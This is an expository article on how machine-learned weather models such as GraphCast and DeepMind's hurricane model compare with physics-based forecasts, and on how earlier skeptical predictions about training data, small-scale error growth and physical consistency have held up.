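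The test covered 69 combinations of quantity and pressure level at 20 lead times, from 12 hours to 10 days, for 1,380 targets in total. GraphCast had a lower RMSE on 90.3 percent of them. The next table shows the share on which its advantage was statistically significant. These scores come from a revised version of the preprint.

| Targets included | Number | GraphCast significantly better |
|---|---|---|
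| All | 1,380 | 89.9% |
| Without the 50 hPa level | 1,280 | 96.9% |
| Without the 50 and 100 hPa levels | 1,180 | 99.7% |

The percentages imply that GraphCast was significantly better on at most one of the 100 targets at 50 hPa, about 20 km up, and on about 64 of the 100 at 100 hPa. At lower altitudes, it did better on almost all targets. It was weakest in the layers given the least weight in training, which are far above the weather most people care about.

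GraphCast's error for Z500 was about 7 to 14 percent smaller than HRES's, depending on the lead time. A version trained only on data up to 2017 was still competitive in 2021, and training on more recent years improved it.

The test left out rain because ERA5's precipitation data have known biases. The team also converted the HRES forecasts to GraphCast's coarser grid, so HRES got no credit for any finer detail it had predicted correctly. The results therefore show, at most, that GraphCast was better at predicting the atmosphere at a scale of about 28 km.

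Lam and colleagues also tested GraphCast on dangerous weather, which they had not specifically trained it to predict. It predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2021 significantly better than HRES at lead times of 18 hours to 4.75 days. For atmospheric rivers, the narrow bands that carry much of the water vapour towards the poles, its error was 25 percent smaller than that of HRES at short lead times and 10 percent smaller at long ones. It was better than HRES at identifying unusual heat five and ten days ahead, but worse at 12 hours.

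### Days 7 to 10

Palmer did not believe that AI would "ever compete seriously" at days 7 to 10. Lam and colleagues give no separate total for that range, but GraphCast's published scores allow a fairly direct check. Excluding the two highest levels leaves 59 combinations of quantity and level, or 413 targets across the seven lead times from day 7 to day 10. GraphCast was significantly better on all but at most four of the 1,180 targets at these levels across all lead times. Even if all four fell between days 7 and 10, it was significantly better on at least 409 of the 413.

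For lead times beyond 3.5 days, the archive holds only HRES forecasts started at midnight and noon, so the GraphCast and HRES forecasts no longer started at the same times of day. The team expected this to favour HRES slightly, so it is unlikely to explain GraphCast's lead.

A more serious objection is that RMSE rewards blurred forecasts. When Lam and colleagues blurred both models' forecasts to minimize each one's RMSE, GraphCast still had the smaller error on 88.0 percent of the 1,380 targets.

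Lam and colleagues did not compare GraphCast with the average of ECMWF's ensemble on these targets. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), an updated benchmark for learned weather models, includes that average for comparison because it often does very well on metrics such as RMSE. The ensemble matters most at long lead times, but GraphCast produced only single forecasts. They called explicit modelling of uncertainty a crucial next step.

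Palmer's claim was about whether learned models could compete seriously, and GraphCast clearly did, beating the leading single forecast in at least 409 of 413 comparisons. Its results did not show that a learned model was better than all of ECMWF's forecasts for days 7 to 10.

### Weather services test the models

DeepMind released GraphCast's code and trained weights, so weather services could adapt the model to their own data. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes one such project. By 2024, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) also had a version of GraphCast that started from GFS data, and ECMWF scientists had described their own learned model, the AIFS.

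NOAA's National Hurricane Center provides an especially useful check because it verifies forecasts that were available in real time. The center tested the learned models with its partners before using any of them for operational decisions, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026). It began using them in operations in late June 2025, its operations chief told AFP in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*.

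Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) published the official results for that season in *Forecast Verification Report*. Every six hours, the center forecasts a storm's position and maximum wind for up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff reconstruct what each storm did and measure the forecast errors. They compare the models on the same set of forecasts, using versions that would have reached forecasters in time.

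The DeepMind entry is an ensemble average, so the average of the US physics-based ensemble is a fairer comparison than a single run. The first table gives mean track errors in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1.85 km).

| Track forecast, 2025 | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
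| DeepMind ensemble average | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 35.1 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| GFS, physics-based | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 30.0 | 78.2 | 159.1 |
| GFS ensemble average | 40.1 | 100.4 | 192.3 | 30.9 | 77.3 | 165.2 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day forecasts had errors about a third smaller than those of ECMWF's model and the GFS ensemble average. At five days, its error was nearly the same as ECMWF's in the Atlantic but much smaller in the eastern Pacific. DeepMind also beat the official forecast at most lead times, but the official forecasters could consult its output, so the individual physics-based models are a cleaner comparison.

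The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same few storms. They exclude the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because the DeepMind model was not yet available.

Its advantage was smaller for intensity. This table gives mean errors in maximum wind, in knots. The statistical baseline uses only the behaviour of past storms and the recent trend of the storm being forecast.

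| Intensity forecast, 2025 | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind ensemble average | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| Official forecast | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Regional hurricane model HFAI, physics-based | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
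| ECMWF, physics-based | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| GFS, physics-based | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| Statistical baseline | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 24.3 |

DeepMind's model roughly matched the official forecasts in the Atlantic but was worse at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. At least one specialised physics-based hurricane model also beat it there from 60 hours onwards. These specialised models cover a limited region in more detail than a global model can.

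ECMWF's learned model had a more uneven season. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it predicted tracks better than ECMWF's physics-based model but showed essentially no skill for intensity. The physics-based model also had little or no intensity skill.

Kate Musgrave, a researcher at Colorado State University who evaluates these models, explains the difference in KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025). Earlier learned models predicted the large-scale winds that steer a storm well, but they did not capture the storm's strength. DeepMind did much better after adding data on how past hurricanes had developed.

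DeepMind's model helped the National Hurricane Center forecast Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that the center predicted Melissa would reach Category 5, the highest category, when it was still in Category 1. The center had never made such a forecast before, and its forecasters said the model had made them more confident. NOAA also ranked the model first for predicting Melissa's track, with results comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast. Wallace Hogsett, the center's science and operations officer, thought that results over a whole season mattered more than those for one storm.

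### Late 2026

The National Hurricane Center has not yet published official verification for the 2026 season. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin wrote in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* that the full 2025 report would come out the following spring, so the next one is probably due in spring 2027. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports an unofficial analysis of the season up to 6 September by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error of all publicly available models in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific, and it also beat the official forecasts.

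The Straits Times also describes a DeepMind paper that *Nature* published in August 2026. On average, the paper's model forecast tropical cyclones three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead. The model's own developers estimate that physics-based weather forecasting in general takes about a decade to gain an extra day.

DeepMind's model is now part of routine forecasting at the National Hurricane Center. In 2026 the center added it to some of the consensus aids that combine several models into one forecast. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, forecasters kept their predictions close to DeepMind's and gave less weight to the physics-based models, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Conventional models at first predicted that the storm would move towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted a track to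 the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning, and Isaias came ashore there, near Destin, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

The center still uses its physics-based models. It also uses learned models from ECMWF and the US National Weather Service, and its director told KJZZ that forecasters rely on a blend of models because every storm poses different problems. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, considers the DeepMind and ECMWF models the most accurate learned ones so far and warns that many others are unproven.

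### From prediction to reversal

The next table gives the number of months from each prediction to December 2022, when the GraphCast preprint appeared; to November 2023, when *Science* published the peer-reviewed version; and to June 2025, when the National Hurricane Center began using learned models in operations. Other weather services may have started earlier, so the last interval is an upper limit on the time to operational use. The intervals for Rasp and Thuerey are ranges because they wrote sometime in the second half of 2020.

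| Prediction | To preprint | To journal | To operational use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueben and Bauer, October 2018: networks that step the atmosphere forward will find it difficult to compete | 50 | 61 | 80 | Weakened |
| Palmer, June 2020: AI will not compete seriously at days 7 to 10 | 30 | 41 | 60 | Contradicted |
| Rasp and Thuerey, 2020: purely data-driven models are unlikely to close the gap | 24–29 | 35–40 | 54–59 | Contradicted at about 28 km; not tested at 10 km |
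| Dueben, October 2020: networks are unlikely to be the future of medium-range forecasting | 26 | 37 | 56 | Strongly weakened |

Palmer's claim about days 7 to 10 failed most clearly. It may have been disproved even sooner than the table suggests, because the wording comes from the version he posted in April 2022. Keisler's preprint was two months old by then, and GraphCast appeared eight months later. The date of operational use matters less here because the hurricane forecasts extend only five days ahead.

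His other claim, that AI was "extremely unlikely" to fully replace NWP in the medium range, has been right so far. It seems less certain than it did in 2020, because forecasters now sometimes follow a learned model over the physics-based ones. But learned models such as GraphCast still need starting states that a physics-based system helps to produce, and Lam and colleagues wrote that their approach should not be seen as a replacement for traditional methods.

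GraphCast closed the gap with physics-based models after training on ERA5 alone, without climate simulations, contrary to Rasp and Thuerey's broad prediction. Their narrower doubt about models with 10 km grids remained open, because GraphCast beat such a model only on a coarser grid.

Dueben and Bauer had said only that competing would be difficult, which is consistent with the four years it took. But GraphCast is the kind of network they were most pessimistic about. Dueben's "unlikely" in October 2020 allowed for some chance of success, so one success cannot refute it. Events have still gone strongly against it, well within the ten years his scale covered.

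ECMWF's January 2021 roadmap did not list the forecast model among the most promising applications of machine learning for the next three years, though it made no prediction that GraphCast could contradict. The GraphCast preprint appeared 23 months later, and by the 2025 hurricane season ECMWF was running its own learned forecast model.

GraphCast did not test the claim by Schultz and colleagues about the whole forecasting chain. Keisler said the most ambitious next step was a system that goes directly from observations to forecasts, and he believed it could in principle outperform the physics-based systems.

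## The argument that there was too little weather data

GraphCast outperformed ECMWF's best single forecast after training on 39 years of past weather. In 2020, the most quantitative reason for doubting learned models was that such a record was far too short. Palmer cited an estimate that it would take about $10^{30}$ years of data to find two states of the atmosphere over the Northern Hemisphere that matched to within observational error. Experiments by Rasp and Thuerey also suggested a shortage of data, though a much less extreme one.

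### How long an analogue takes to appear

An analogue is a past atmospheric state so close to the present one that the weather that followed it could serve as a forecast. Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily maps for analogues and found many mediocre matches but no good ones. A mediocre match is little use because small differences grow. If the past state differs from today's by more than the observational error, the forecast starts with a larger error than one from a physics-based model.

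Palmer took his figure from a 1994 article by Van den Dool, who related the length of the record to the closeness of the best match and to the number of independent ways in which the flow can vary. A simplified version shows why the answer is so large. Suppose that $d$ independent numbers describe the atmosphere, and that a past state picked at random matches today's in any one of them with probability $p$. It matches in all of them with probability $p^d$, so the average number of independent states one has to search is

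$$n = \frac{1}{p^d}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $d = 30$, this gives $10^{30}$ states. If the atmosphere produces one independent state per day, the wait is about $3\times10^{27}$ years, and raising $d$ to 33 takes it past $10^{30}$ years. A forecaster needs a match for today's state, which is harder to find than a match between any two states in the record. Because $n$ states form about $n^2/2$ pairs, the first matching pair in this example should turn up after roughly $10^{15}$ states.

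The result depends mostly on $d$. With $p$ at 0.1 and only four numbers to match, the wait is 10,000 days, or 27 years, which is shorter than the ERA5 record. Van den Dool accordingly allowed that natural analogues might exist over small areas, and Rasp and colleagues noted that weather patterns recur only on local scales. Accepting a looser match helps less, since with $p = 0.5$ and $d = 30$ the wait is still about three million years.

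### Why a learned rule needs less data

The estimate is a good argument against forecasting by looking up whole-hemisphere analogues. Palmer extended it to AI by asking how much training data would supply "adequate data analogues" for medium-range prediction. That question assumes that a network forecasts by finding a close match for the whole state, as Lorenz tried to do. A network can instead learn a rule for how the weather changes and apply it to states that have never occurred.

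In his own article, Van den Dool proposed building an analogue by combining several past maps, and he found at least one task on which these constructed analogues clearly did better than natural ones. If 30 numbers describe a state, a weighted sum of 30 sufficiently different past states can reproduce it exactly, because finding the weights means solving 30 equations with 30 unknowns. If the weather also evolves linearly, the same weighted sum of the 30 states that followed is the correct forecast. So in the linear case 30 past states are enough, whereas exact matching needs $10^{30}$.

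The atmosphere may be close to linear over a few hours, though not over several days. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, found that GraphCast and another learned model still performed well when cut down to a single processing layer. They took this to suggest that a linear model can approximate six-hour changes well. The evidence is indirect, and a linear rule alone forecasts poorly several days ahead. When Rasp and colleagues applied one repeatedly in six-hour steps on a coarse grid, its five-day Z500 error was 810 m² s⁻², about the same as the 816 from forecasting the average for that week of the year.

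A nonlinear rule can also be easy to learn if it is local. For example, a ring of 30 cells, each holding a digit from 0 to 9, has $10^{30}$ possible states. But if each cell's next digit depends only on its present digit and those of its two neighbours, and every cell follows the same rule, the rule has only 1,000 cases. Each snapshot of the ring, paired with the one that follows it, provides 30 examples. After 300 unrelated pairs, an observer has 9,000 examples, an average of nine per case, and has probably seen every case at least once. An observer who has seen every case can predict the next state of any such ring, and can repeat the step to look further ahead, without having seen the same state twice.

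A network may therefore need less than $10^{30}$ years of data, but 40 years could still be too few. Atmospheric variables take continuous values, and the rule has many more than three inputs. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps also applies the rule 40 times, so small errors in it can grow large. Experiments are needed to find out how much data a sufficiently accurate rule requires.

Palmer also made a version of the argument that applies more directly to neural networks. Meteorologists can calculate which small changes to the starting state would most improve a particular forecast. These changes consist mainly of features that are smaller than a typical weather system but grow into large features over the following days. Palmer thought a scheme trained on limited data would work well only if the important information lay in the few large patterns that account for most of the variation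 in past weather. He expected it to handle the smaller features badly because they account for little of that variation.

That would be a serious problem for a model that reduced each map to its leading patterns before forecasting. GraphCast uses the values on a 28 km grid, so its input includes the small features. It may use them less well than a physics-based model does, but its average errors at days 7 to 10 were still smaller.

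### Counting the training examples

Forty years of hourly data contain about 350,000 snapshots of global weather, but consecutive snapshots are very similar. In 2020, Rasp and colleagues estimated that the record contains only about 15,000 separate samples if a new weather situation arises every day. They thought it was hard to say, before trying, whether a complex network could learn from so few samples without overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of the training data that don't recur in new data.

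The count changes if the network learns one rule for all places. Each grid point in each field is then an example of how local conditions develop. ERA5's 0.25-degree grid has 721 by 1,440 points, so the total is

$$350{,}640 \times 1{,}038{,}240 \approx 3.6\times10^{11}$$

This number greatly overstates the evidence, because the examples are strongly correlated. Conditions at one point are much like those 28 km away, or an hour later. A rough correction is to count one sample per day for each million square kilometres of the Earth's surface. There are about 510 such areas, which gives between seven and eight million samples. The choice of area is a guess, and weather in distant places is not fully independent. Even so, the result is about 500 times as large as 15,000 and nearly 50,000 times smaller than $3.6\times10^{11}$.

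A network benefits from these extra examples only if its design lets it apply what it learns in one place to other places. Designers achieve this by making locations share weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Rasp and colleagues built two simple models for a grid of 32 by 64 points, one without shared weights and one with them. Both predicted two fields, so each had 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The linear model had a separate weight for every pair of input and output, or about 16.8 million. The convolutional network had only 313,858 weights because it passes the same small filters over every part of the map. Each training map therefore gives a filter 2,048 examples to learn from, one per grid point.

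The assumption behind shared weights is only approximately true. The Earth's rotation deflects wind differently at different latitudes, and the cells of a latitude-longitude grid are narrower near the poles. Networks can account for these differences if they receive latitude and land height as inputs, because the shared rule can then give different results in different places.

It also helps that weather disturbances travel at limited speed. Rasp and Thuerey cite estimates from physics-based models that a disturbance takes five to six days to cross the Atlantic, roughly 1,000 km a day or 250 km in six hours. Some pressure waves travel much faster, so the region that matters has no sharp edge. But tomorrow morning's weather in London depends mainly on conditions fairly close by, while the weather three days ahead depends on a much larger region. Going from six hours to three days multiplies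 the distance by 12 and the area by 144. A network that predicts three days ahead in one step therefore has many more relevant inputs and more chances to fit accidental correlations among them.

A more recent experiment suggests how local the rule can be. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the weather six hours ahead. In each layer, points exchanged information only within windows of about 9 by 18 degrees. Larger windows barely improved the forecasts, while smaller ones began to make them worse. The windows shifted from one layer to the next, so information could still travel beyond a single window over several layers.

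### Rasp and Thuerey's experiment

In 2020, nobody could tell from this how accurate a network trained on 40 years of data would be, so Rasp and Thuerey tried to find out. They used a 5.625-degree grid, with 2,048 points spaced about 625 km apart at the equator. Their network had 19 residual blocks, each applying two convolutions and adding the result to its input, so that the block only had to learn a correction to that input. The inputs to the network included wind, temperature, humidity and geopotential at seven levels, for the present and for six and twelve hours earlier.

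They trained a separate network for each lead time for the direct forecasts, and a single network that received the lead time as an extra input for the continuous forecasts. To make up for the short record, they first trained on 150 years of climate model output, then adjusted the network using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, with a learning rate 100 times lower. The table shows Z500 errors in m² s⁻² at three and five days.

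| Training data | Direct, 3 days | Direct, 5 days | Continuous, 3 days | Continuous, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 only | 314 | 561 | 331 | 545 |
| Climate simulation only | 323 | 561 | 330 | 548 |
| Climate simulation, then ERA5 | 268 | 523 | 284 | 499 |

The operational IFS had errors of 154 at three days and 334 at five days. Pretraining on the climate simulation reduced the networks' three-day errors by about 15 percent and their five-day errors by 7 to 8 percent, which suggests that they had previously had too little data. Networks trained only on simulated weather predicted real weather about as well as those trained on ERA5.

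Rasp and Thuerey expected the data shortage to be worse at longer lead times. Similar starting states lead to a wider range of outcomes after five days than after one, and a network trained on squared error has to estimate the average outcome. The error of an average of $n$ independent outcomes with spread $\sigma$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so if the spread doubles, the network needs four times as many examples for the same accuracy. The networks did overfit more at longer lead times, but pretraining did not reduce the Z500 error more at five days than at three.

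Rasp and Thuerey also looked at which changes in the input would most affect a forecast for London. On average, the important region was west of the city, as a meteorologist would expect. But one three-day forecast was also sensitive to conditions across North America and as far away as Hawaii, which they considered physically implausible and a sign of overfitting. If a pattern over eastern North America often occurs together with one over the Pacific, a network may link both to the weather in Europe, even though only the first affects it within three days.

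To estimate what a larger network could achieve, Rasp and Thuerey trained smaller ones. They cut the number of channels, the separate feature maps in each layer, from 128 to 64, 32 and 16, and each cut left about a quarter as many weights. Larger networks made better forecasts, but each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the gap between training and test errors widened. Changing the number of layers had a similar effect. They concluded that there was probably "a ceiling in skill for a given amount of training data".

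Because of this result, they doubted that neural networks could challenge operational models with 10 km grids. A finer grid would need a larger network, which would overfit without more data, but most climate simulations had a resolution of only about 100 km.

The experiment had limitations, several of which they pointed out. They used the same settings to limit overfitting for every network size, although a larger network may need stronger ones. They also mentioned recent findings that test error can fall again when an overfitting network is made even larger. In a separate test, they trained networks on grids of 22.5, 11.25 and 5.625 degrees, and each finer grid gave better forecasts, even when they scored all the forecasts on the coarsest grid. The experiment therefore showed improvement leveling off with network size only for one grid and one way of forecasting, and they already had evidence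 that a finer grid would help.

### How later models got past the ceiling

The next table compares GraphCast with Rasp and Thuerey's 2020 networks. The number of weights in the 2020 networks is estimated from the sizes of their layers.

| | 2020 networks | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 years used for training | 1979–2015 | 1979–2017 |
| Simulated climate data | 150 years | None |
| Grid points | 2,048 | 1,038,240 |
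| Pressure levels | 7 | 37 |
| Forecasting method | One jump to the chosen lead time | Repeated six-hour steps |
| Weights | About 6 million | About 37 million |
| Training | About a day on one graphics card | About four weeks on 32 chips |

GraphCast's training record was hardly any longer than the earlier network's, but it contained far more information for each year. Its grid had about 500 times as many points, while the network had only about six times as many weights. The finer grid also makes short forecast steps easier to learn. A storm that moves 250 km in six hours crosses about nine cells of a 28 km grid, but less than half a cell of a 625 km grid, where its movement is hard to see.

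Short steps had not looked promising in 2020. When Rasp and colleagues ran a simple convolutional network in six-hour steps, its five-day Z500 error was 1,559, about twice the 757 of a network that predicted five days ahead directly. Rasp and Thuerey saw errors compound in the same way when they tried short steps with their own design. Training a network over several consecutive steps was a known remedy, but they thought it would take too much computing power for a network as large as theirs. Lam and colleagues had the computing power to train GraphCast over up to 12 steps.

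No published experiment has changed these features one at a time from the 2020 design to GraphCast's, so their separate contributions are uncertain. Subramanian and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by deliberately using a standard transformer with few adaptations to weather. They trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2016, using the full 0.25-degree grid. A version with 204 million weights matched GraphCast's accuracy on forecasts for 2020 after about six hours of training on 32 graphics processors. Reaching that accuracy therefore required neither GraphCast's special mesh nor a month of computing.

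An earlier version had already beaten ECMWF's HRES without any multi-step training, after processing 384,000 fields, or little more than one pass through the training record. So the ERA5 record was long enough for a network to beat the best physics-based forecast, at least on the standard error scores, without going over the data many times.

### Whether a data limit is now visible

Researchers have since looked for the point at which more computing stops helping. Yu and colleagues trained five weather models and found that the error on new data, $\mathcal{L}$, fell as a power of the amount of data, $D$:

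$$\mathcal{L}(D)=\alpha D^{-\beta}$$

For Aurora, the model that gained most from extra data, $\beta$ was about 0.51, so ten times as much data reduced the error measure by a factor of 3.2. For GraphCast it was 0.36, which gives a factor of 2.3. But $D$ is the number of samples a model has processed so far in training, not the length of the historical record. According to Subramanian and colleagues, these runs ended before a full pass through the record. They therefore show that processing more samples from the same 42-year record helps, but not what happens once a model has processed the whole record.

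Subramanian and colleagues trained networks of different sizes at each of several computing budgets to find the best balance between a larger network and longer training. The error fell steadily as the budget grew to $6\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. They used this trend to predict the errors of two larger runs, with 5 and 37.5 times that budget, but both runs did worse than predicted. The smaller run trained a network with 385 million weights on about 6 passes through the weather record, and the larger trained one with 1.24 billion weights on about 14 passes.

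They thought overfitting to a limited record was the most likely reason. Stronger measures against overfitting narrowed the gap between the larger network's training and validation errors, but the network still fell short of the predicted accuracy. Imperfect tuning might account for part of the shortfall, because they lacked the resources to try several learning rates at that size. They tested only networks that make single forecasts, and noted that models trained to produce probabilities might behave differently.

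In their results, the best number of training samples grew in proportion to the amount of computing raised to the power 0.431, so training a larger model with ten times as much computing would take roughly 2.7 times as many samples. To supply them without repeating the data more often, the 38-year training record would have to grow to about 100 years, but ERA5 goes back only to 1940.

Smaller networks seem able to train on the same weather record more times before they overfit badly. According to Subramanian and colleagues, GraphCast processed 9.6 million examples in its main training stage, which is at least 28 passes through its 39 years of data, even if it used every hourly field. It did not overfit badly, probably because it has about one thirty-fourth as many weights as their largest network and so less capacity to memorise. Rasp and Thuerey had seen the same relation between size and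 overfitting in 2020. They were right that a fixed record eventually limits what larger networks can gain, but networks surpassed the accuracy of the IFS before reaching that limit.

Other researchers have tested whether the length of the record matters by leaving out the oldest years. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) describes a model that combines a physics-based solver with neural networks. On a 2.8-degree grid, its weather forecasts did not improve when the training data went back further than 21 years. A version without the solver needed about as much data, so the built-in physics did not explain the result. In both versions, the network treated each vertical column of air separately, and the developers suspected that this reduced the amount of data needed.

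*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports a similar test of ECMWF's learned model. Leaving out data from 1979 to 1992 made no difference to forecasts for the northern hemisphere and only a small difference for the southern hemisphere. However, both versions were trained further on data from 2016 to 2022, and this later training strongly influenced the final model.

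These findings do not necessarily rule out a data shortage, because old years are not equivalent to new ones. ERA5 drew on fewer and different observations in earlier decades, so its older fields resemble today's less closely. The 2.8-degree model was also small, and a larger network might have used data that it could not. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) describes a model trained on only eight years of data. Doubling its single-step training from 30,000 to 60,000 iterations brought no significant improvement, and the model needed only 10 to 20 percent as many iterations as other models. Its developers attributed this at least partly to the short record.

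The limit also differs between parts of the forecast. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang, 2026) repeated Subramanian and colleagues' analysis for forecasts of up to ten days, looking at each of 71 quantities separately. The error averaged over all quantities could follow a smooth trend while forecasts of many individual quantities got worse at long lead times. More data or computing may therefore improve a model's overall score without improving the forecast a particular user needs.

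The original worry about data holds up best for rare events. Much of Palmer's essay is about extremes such as the 2018 floods in Kerala. A week before the floods, ECMWF's ensemble gave a probability of about 30 percent for rainfall two standard deviations above normal, while an Indian scientist put the actual event at close to 15 standard deviations. A 40-year record contains few or no such events. A network that learns general rules may still predict some of them, as GraphCast did with tropical cyclones, but one that learns to recognise extremes directly has only as many positive examples as there are extremes in the record.

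*Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) tested that second approach with a climate model, which can generate as many years of weather as researchers want. The network's skill improved very slowly as the record grew. With 100 years of training data, more than any reanalysis offered, it could not reproduce even the predictability that came from soil moisture alone. With less data, the network did best when it used information from a smaller area. Similarly, in Van den Dool's estimate, a short record can only provide matches for a small region.

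## The argument that forecasts need the laws of physics

Some doubts about learned models would have remained even with a longer weather record. The equations in a physics-based model hold for any state of the atmosphere, including states nobody has observed, while a network has only what it learned from past examples. Skeptics argued that a network might miss small features that decide the forecast, link places that have no physical connection, or fail in weather more extreme than any in its training data. They added that it would still need a physics-based system to supply its training data and starting states.

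### Small features that grow

Palmer's doubt about small features relies on a common way of summarising weather maps. The method finds the single pattern that accounts for the most variation across thousands of past maps, removes it, then finds the next one, and so on. The first few patterns are large and explain much of the variation, while the later ones are small and explain hardly any.

Forecasters can't safely ignore all the small patterns, because some of them grow. The wind carries along disturbances in the wind itself, so a slight kink in a strong current can draw energy from that current. Suppose a large pattern typically varies by 100 units and a small one by 1. The small one accounts for about 0.01 percent of their combined variance, but if it doubles every day, it reaches 128 units after a week and exceeds the large one. A scheme that ignored it would forecast tomorrow's weather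 well but next week's badly. This is why Palmer doubted that data-driven schemes could compete at days 7 to 10. He also thought finer grids had improved physics-based models partly by letting them represent these features.

Even a network whose input includes the small features may not learn how they grow, because ignoring them barely worsens its score on a six-hour forecast.

Selz (2023) tested error growth in Pangu-Weather, the learned model that appeared a month before GraphCast. The test used five forecasts from slightly different starting states and measured how quickly they diverged. For comparison, it did the same with ICON, a physics-based model developed in Germany. The measure of divergence was the variance of the wind among the five forecasts, at a height of about 9 km:

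$$\text{DKE} = \text{var}(u) + \text{var}(v)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the eastward and northward wind, and DKE is difference kinetic energy. The differences between the starting states came from ECMWF's estimate of the errors in its analyses. One set of runs used these differences at full size, and another used them at a thousandth of that size, as if the observations were almost perfect.

At full size, the two models behaved similarly. ICON's DKE grew exponentially at a rate of 1.7 per day. Pangu-Weather's shrank at first, then grew at 2.2 per day. After three days, ICON's DKE was 1.9 times as large as Pangu-Weather's. They also roughly agreed on where the forecasts diverged most, with a correlation of 0.56 between their maps.

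When the starting differences were tiny, ICON's forecasts diverged extremely fast in the first few hours, especially around thunderstorms. Pangu-Weather's forecasts diverged at nearly the same slow rate as before, and after three days their DKE was about 100,000 times too low. Taken literally, Pangu-Weather's results imply that better observations could extend weather forecasts without limit. Physics-based models imply a limit of about two weeks, because tiny errors grow so fast that shrinking them further barely extends the forecast. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

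Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the test with six learned models, including GraphCast. In ICON on a 2.5 km grid, DKE grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a larger model, showed no such growth. The other four showed some fast early growth, but it looked like noise spread evenly over the map and wasn't closely connected with rain. In two of them, the growth disappeared when Selz and Craig used CPUs instead of GPUs, so there it came from rounding in the computer rather than from anything the models had learned about storms.

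The learned models' maps are smoother than their grids require, but this alone doesn't explain the failure, because ICON on an 80 km grid was about as smooth as most of them and still showed the burst. Selz and Craig think the training data are the more likely cause, since the models' size and design made little difference. Every analysis contains errors far larger than any a butterfly would cause, so the historical record has no examples of how a tiny error develops.

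Palmer was therefore right that learned models can miss a real process by which small features affect large ones, but wrong about how much this matters for present forecasts. Today's starting errors are large enough to grow directly on the scale of ordinary weather systems, and all six learned models reproduced that growth from about the second day. Physics-based forecasts have the same starting errors, so on average they gain little from simulating the butterfly effect correctly.

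That could change, because Selz estimates that the butterfly effect would take over if starting errors fell to 10 or 20 percent of their current size. DKE is a squared quantity, so cutting the errors to a tenth would cut it to a hundredth, and at ICON's growth rate it would take about 2.7 days to grow back to its current level. Forecasts have gained roughly a day per decade, so reaching that point might take more than twenty years. But the estimate is an average for the middle latitudes. The missing process may already reduce accuracy in the tropics, where thunderstorms matter more, and in some extreme situations elsewhere.

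### Conservation laws and false links

Physics-based models include equations for the conservation of mass, which means that air cannot appear from nowhere. Schultz and colleagues warned that a purely data-driven model might violate such laws and learn false relationships. They recommended building some physics into the network. In one study they cite, researchers predicted lake temperatures with a network that was penalised during training for physically impossible results. The penalty reduced the network's systematic errors and improved its predictions on new data. A network that has to conserve mass also doesn't need to learn that rule during training.

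They added that physics-based models are less physically consistent than newcomers tend to assume. Solving the equations on a grid does not always conserve mass or energy exactly. A parameterization and the resolved flow may also both act to produce the same cloud, and post-processing then changes the output without regard to physics. A good forecast therefore doesn't need perfect consistency, though large violations might still ruin it.

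The clearest example of a false link is Rasp and Thuerey's three-day forecast for London, which was sensitive to conditions as far away as Hawaii. The sensitivities made more sense when averaged over many forecasts. For London, positive and negative effects alternated across the Atlantic, as expected from the large waves that travel east in the middle latitudes. For Barbados, where no such waves dominate, the area that influenced the forecast was roughly circular. So their network had learned mostly sensible connections, plus some false ones that affected individual forecasts.

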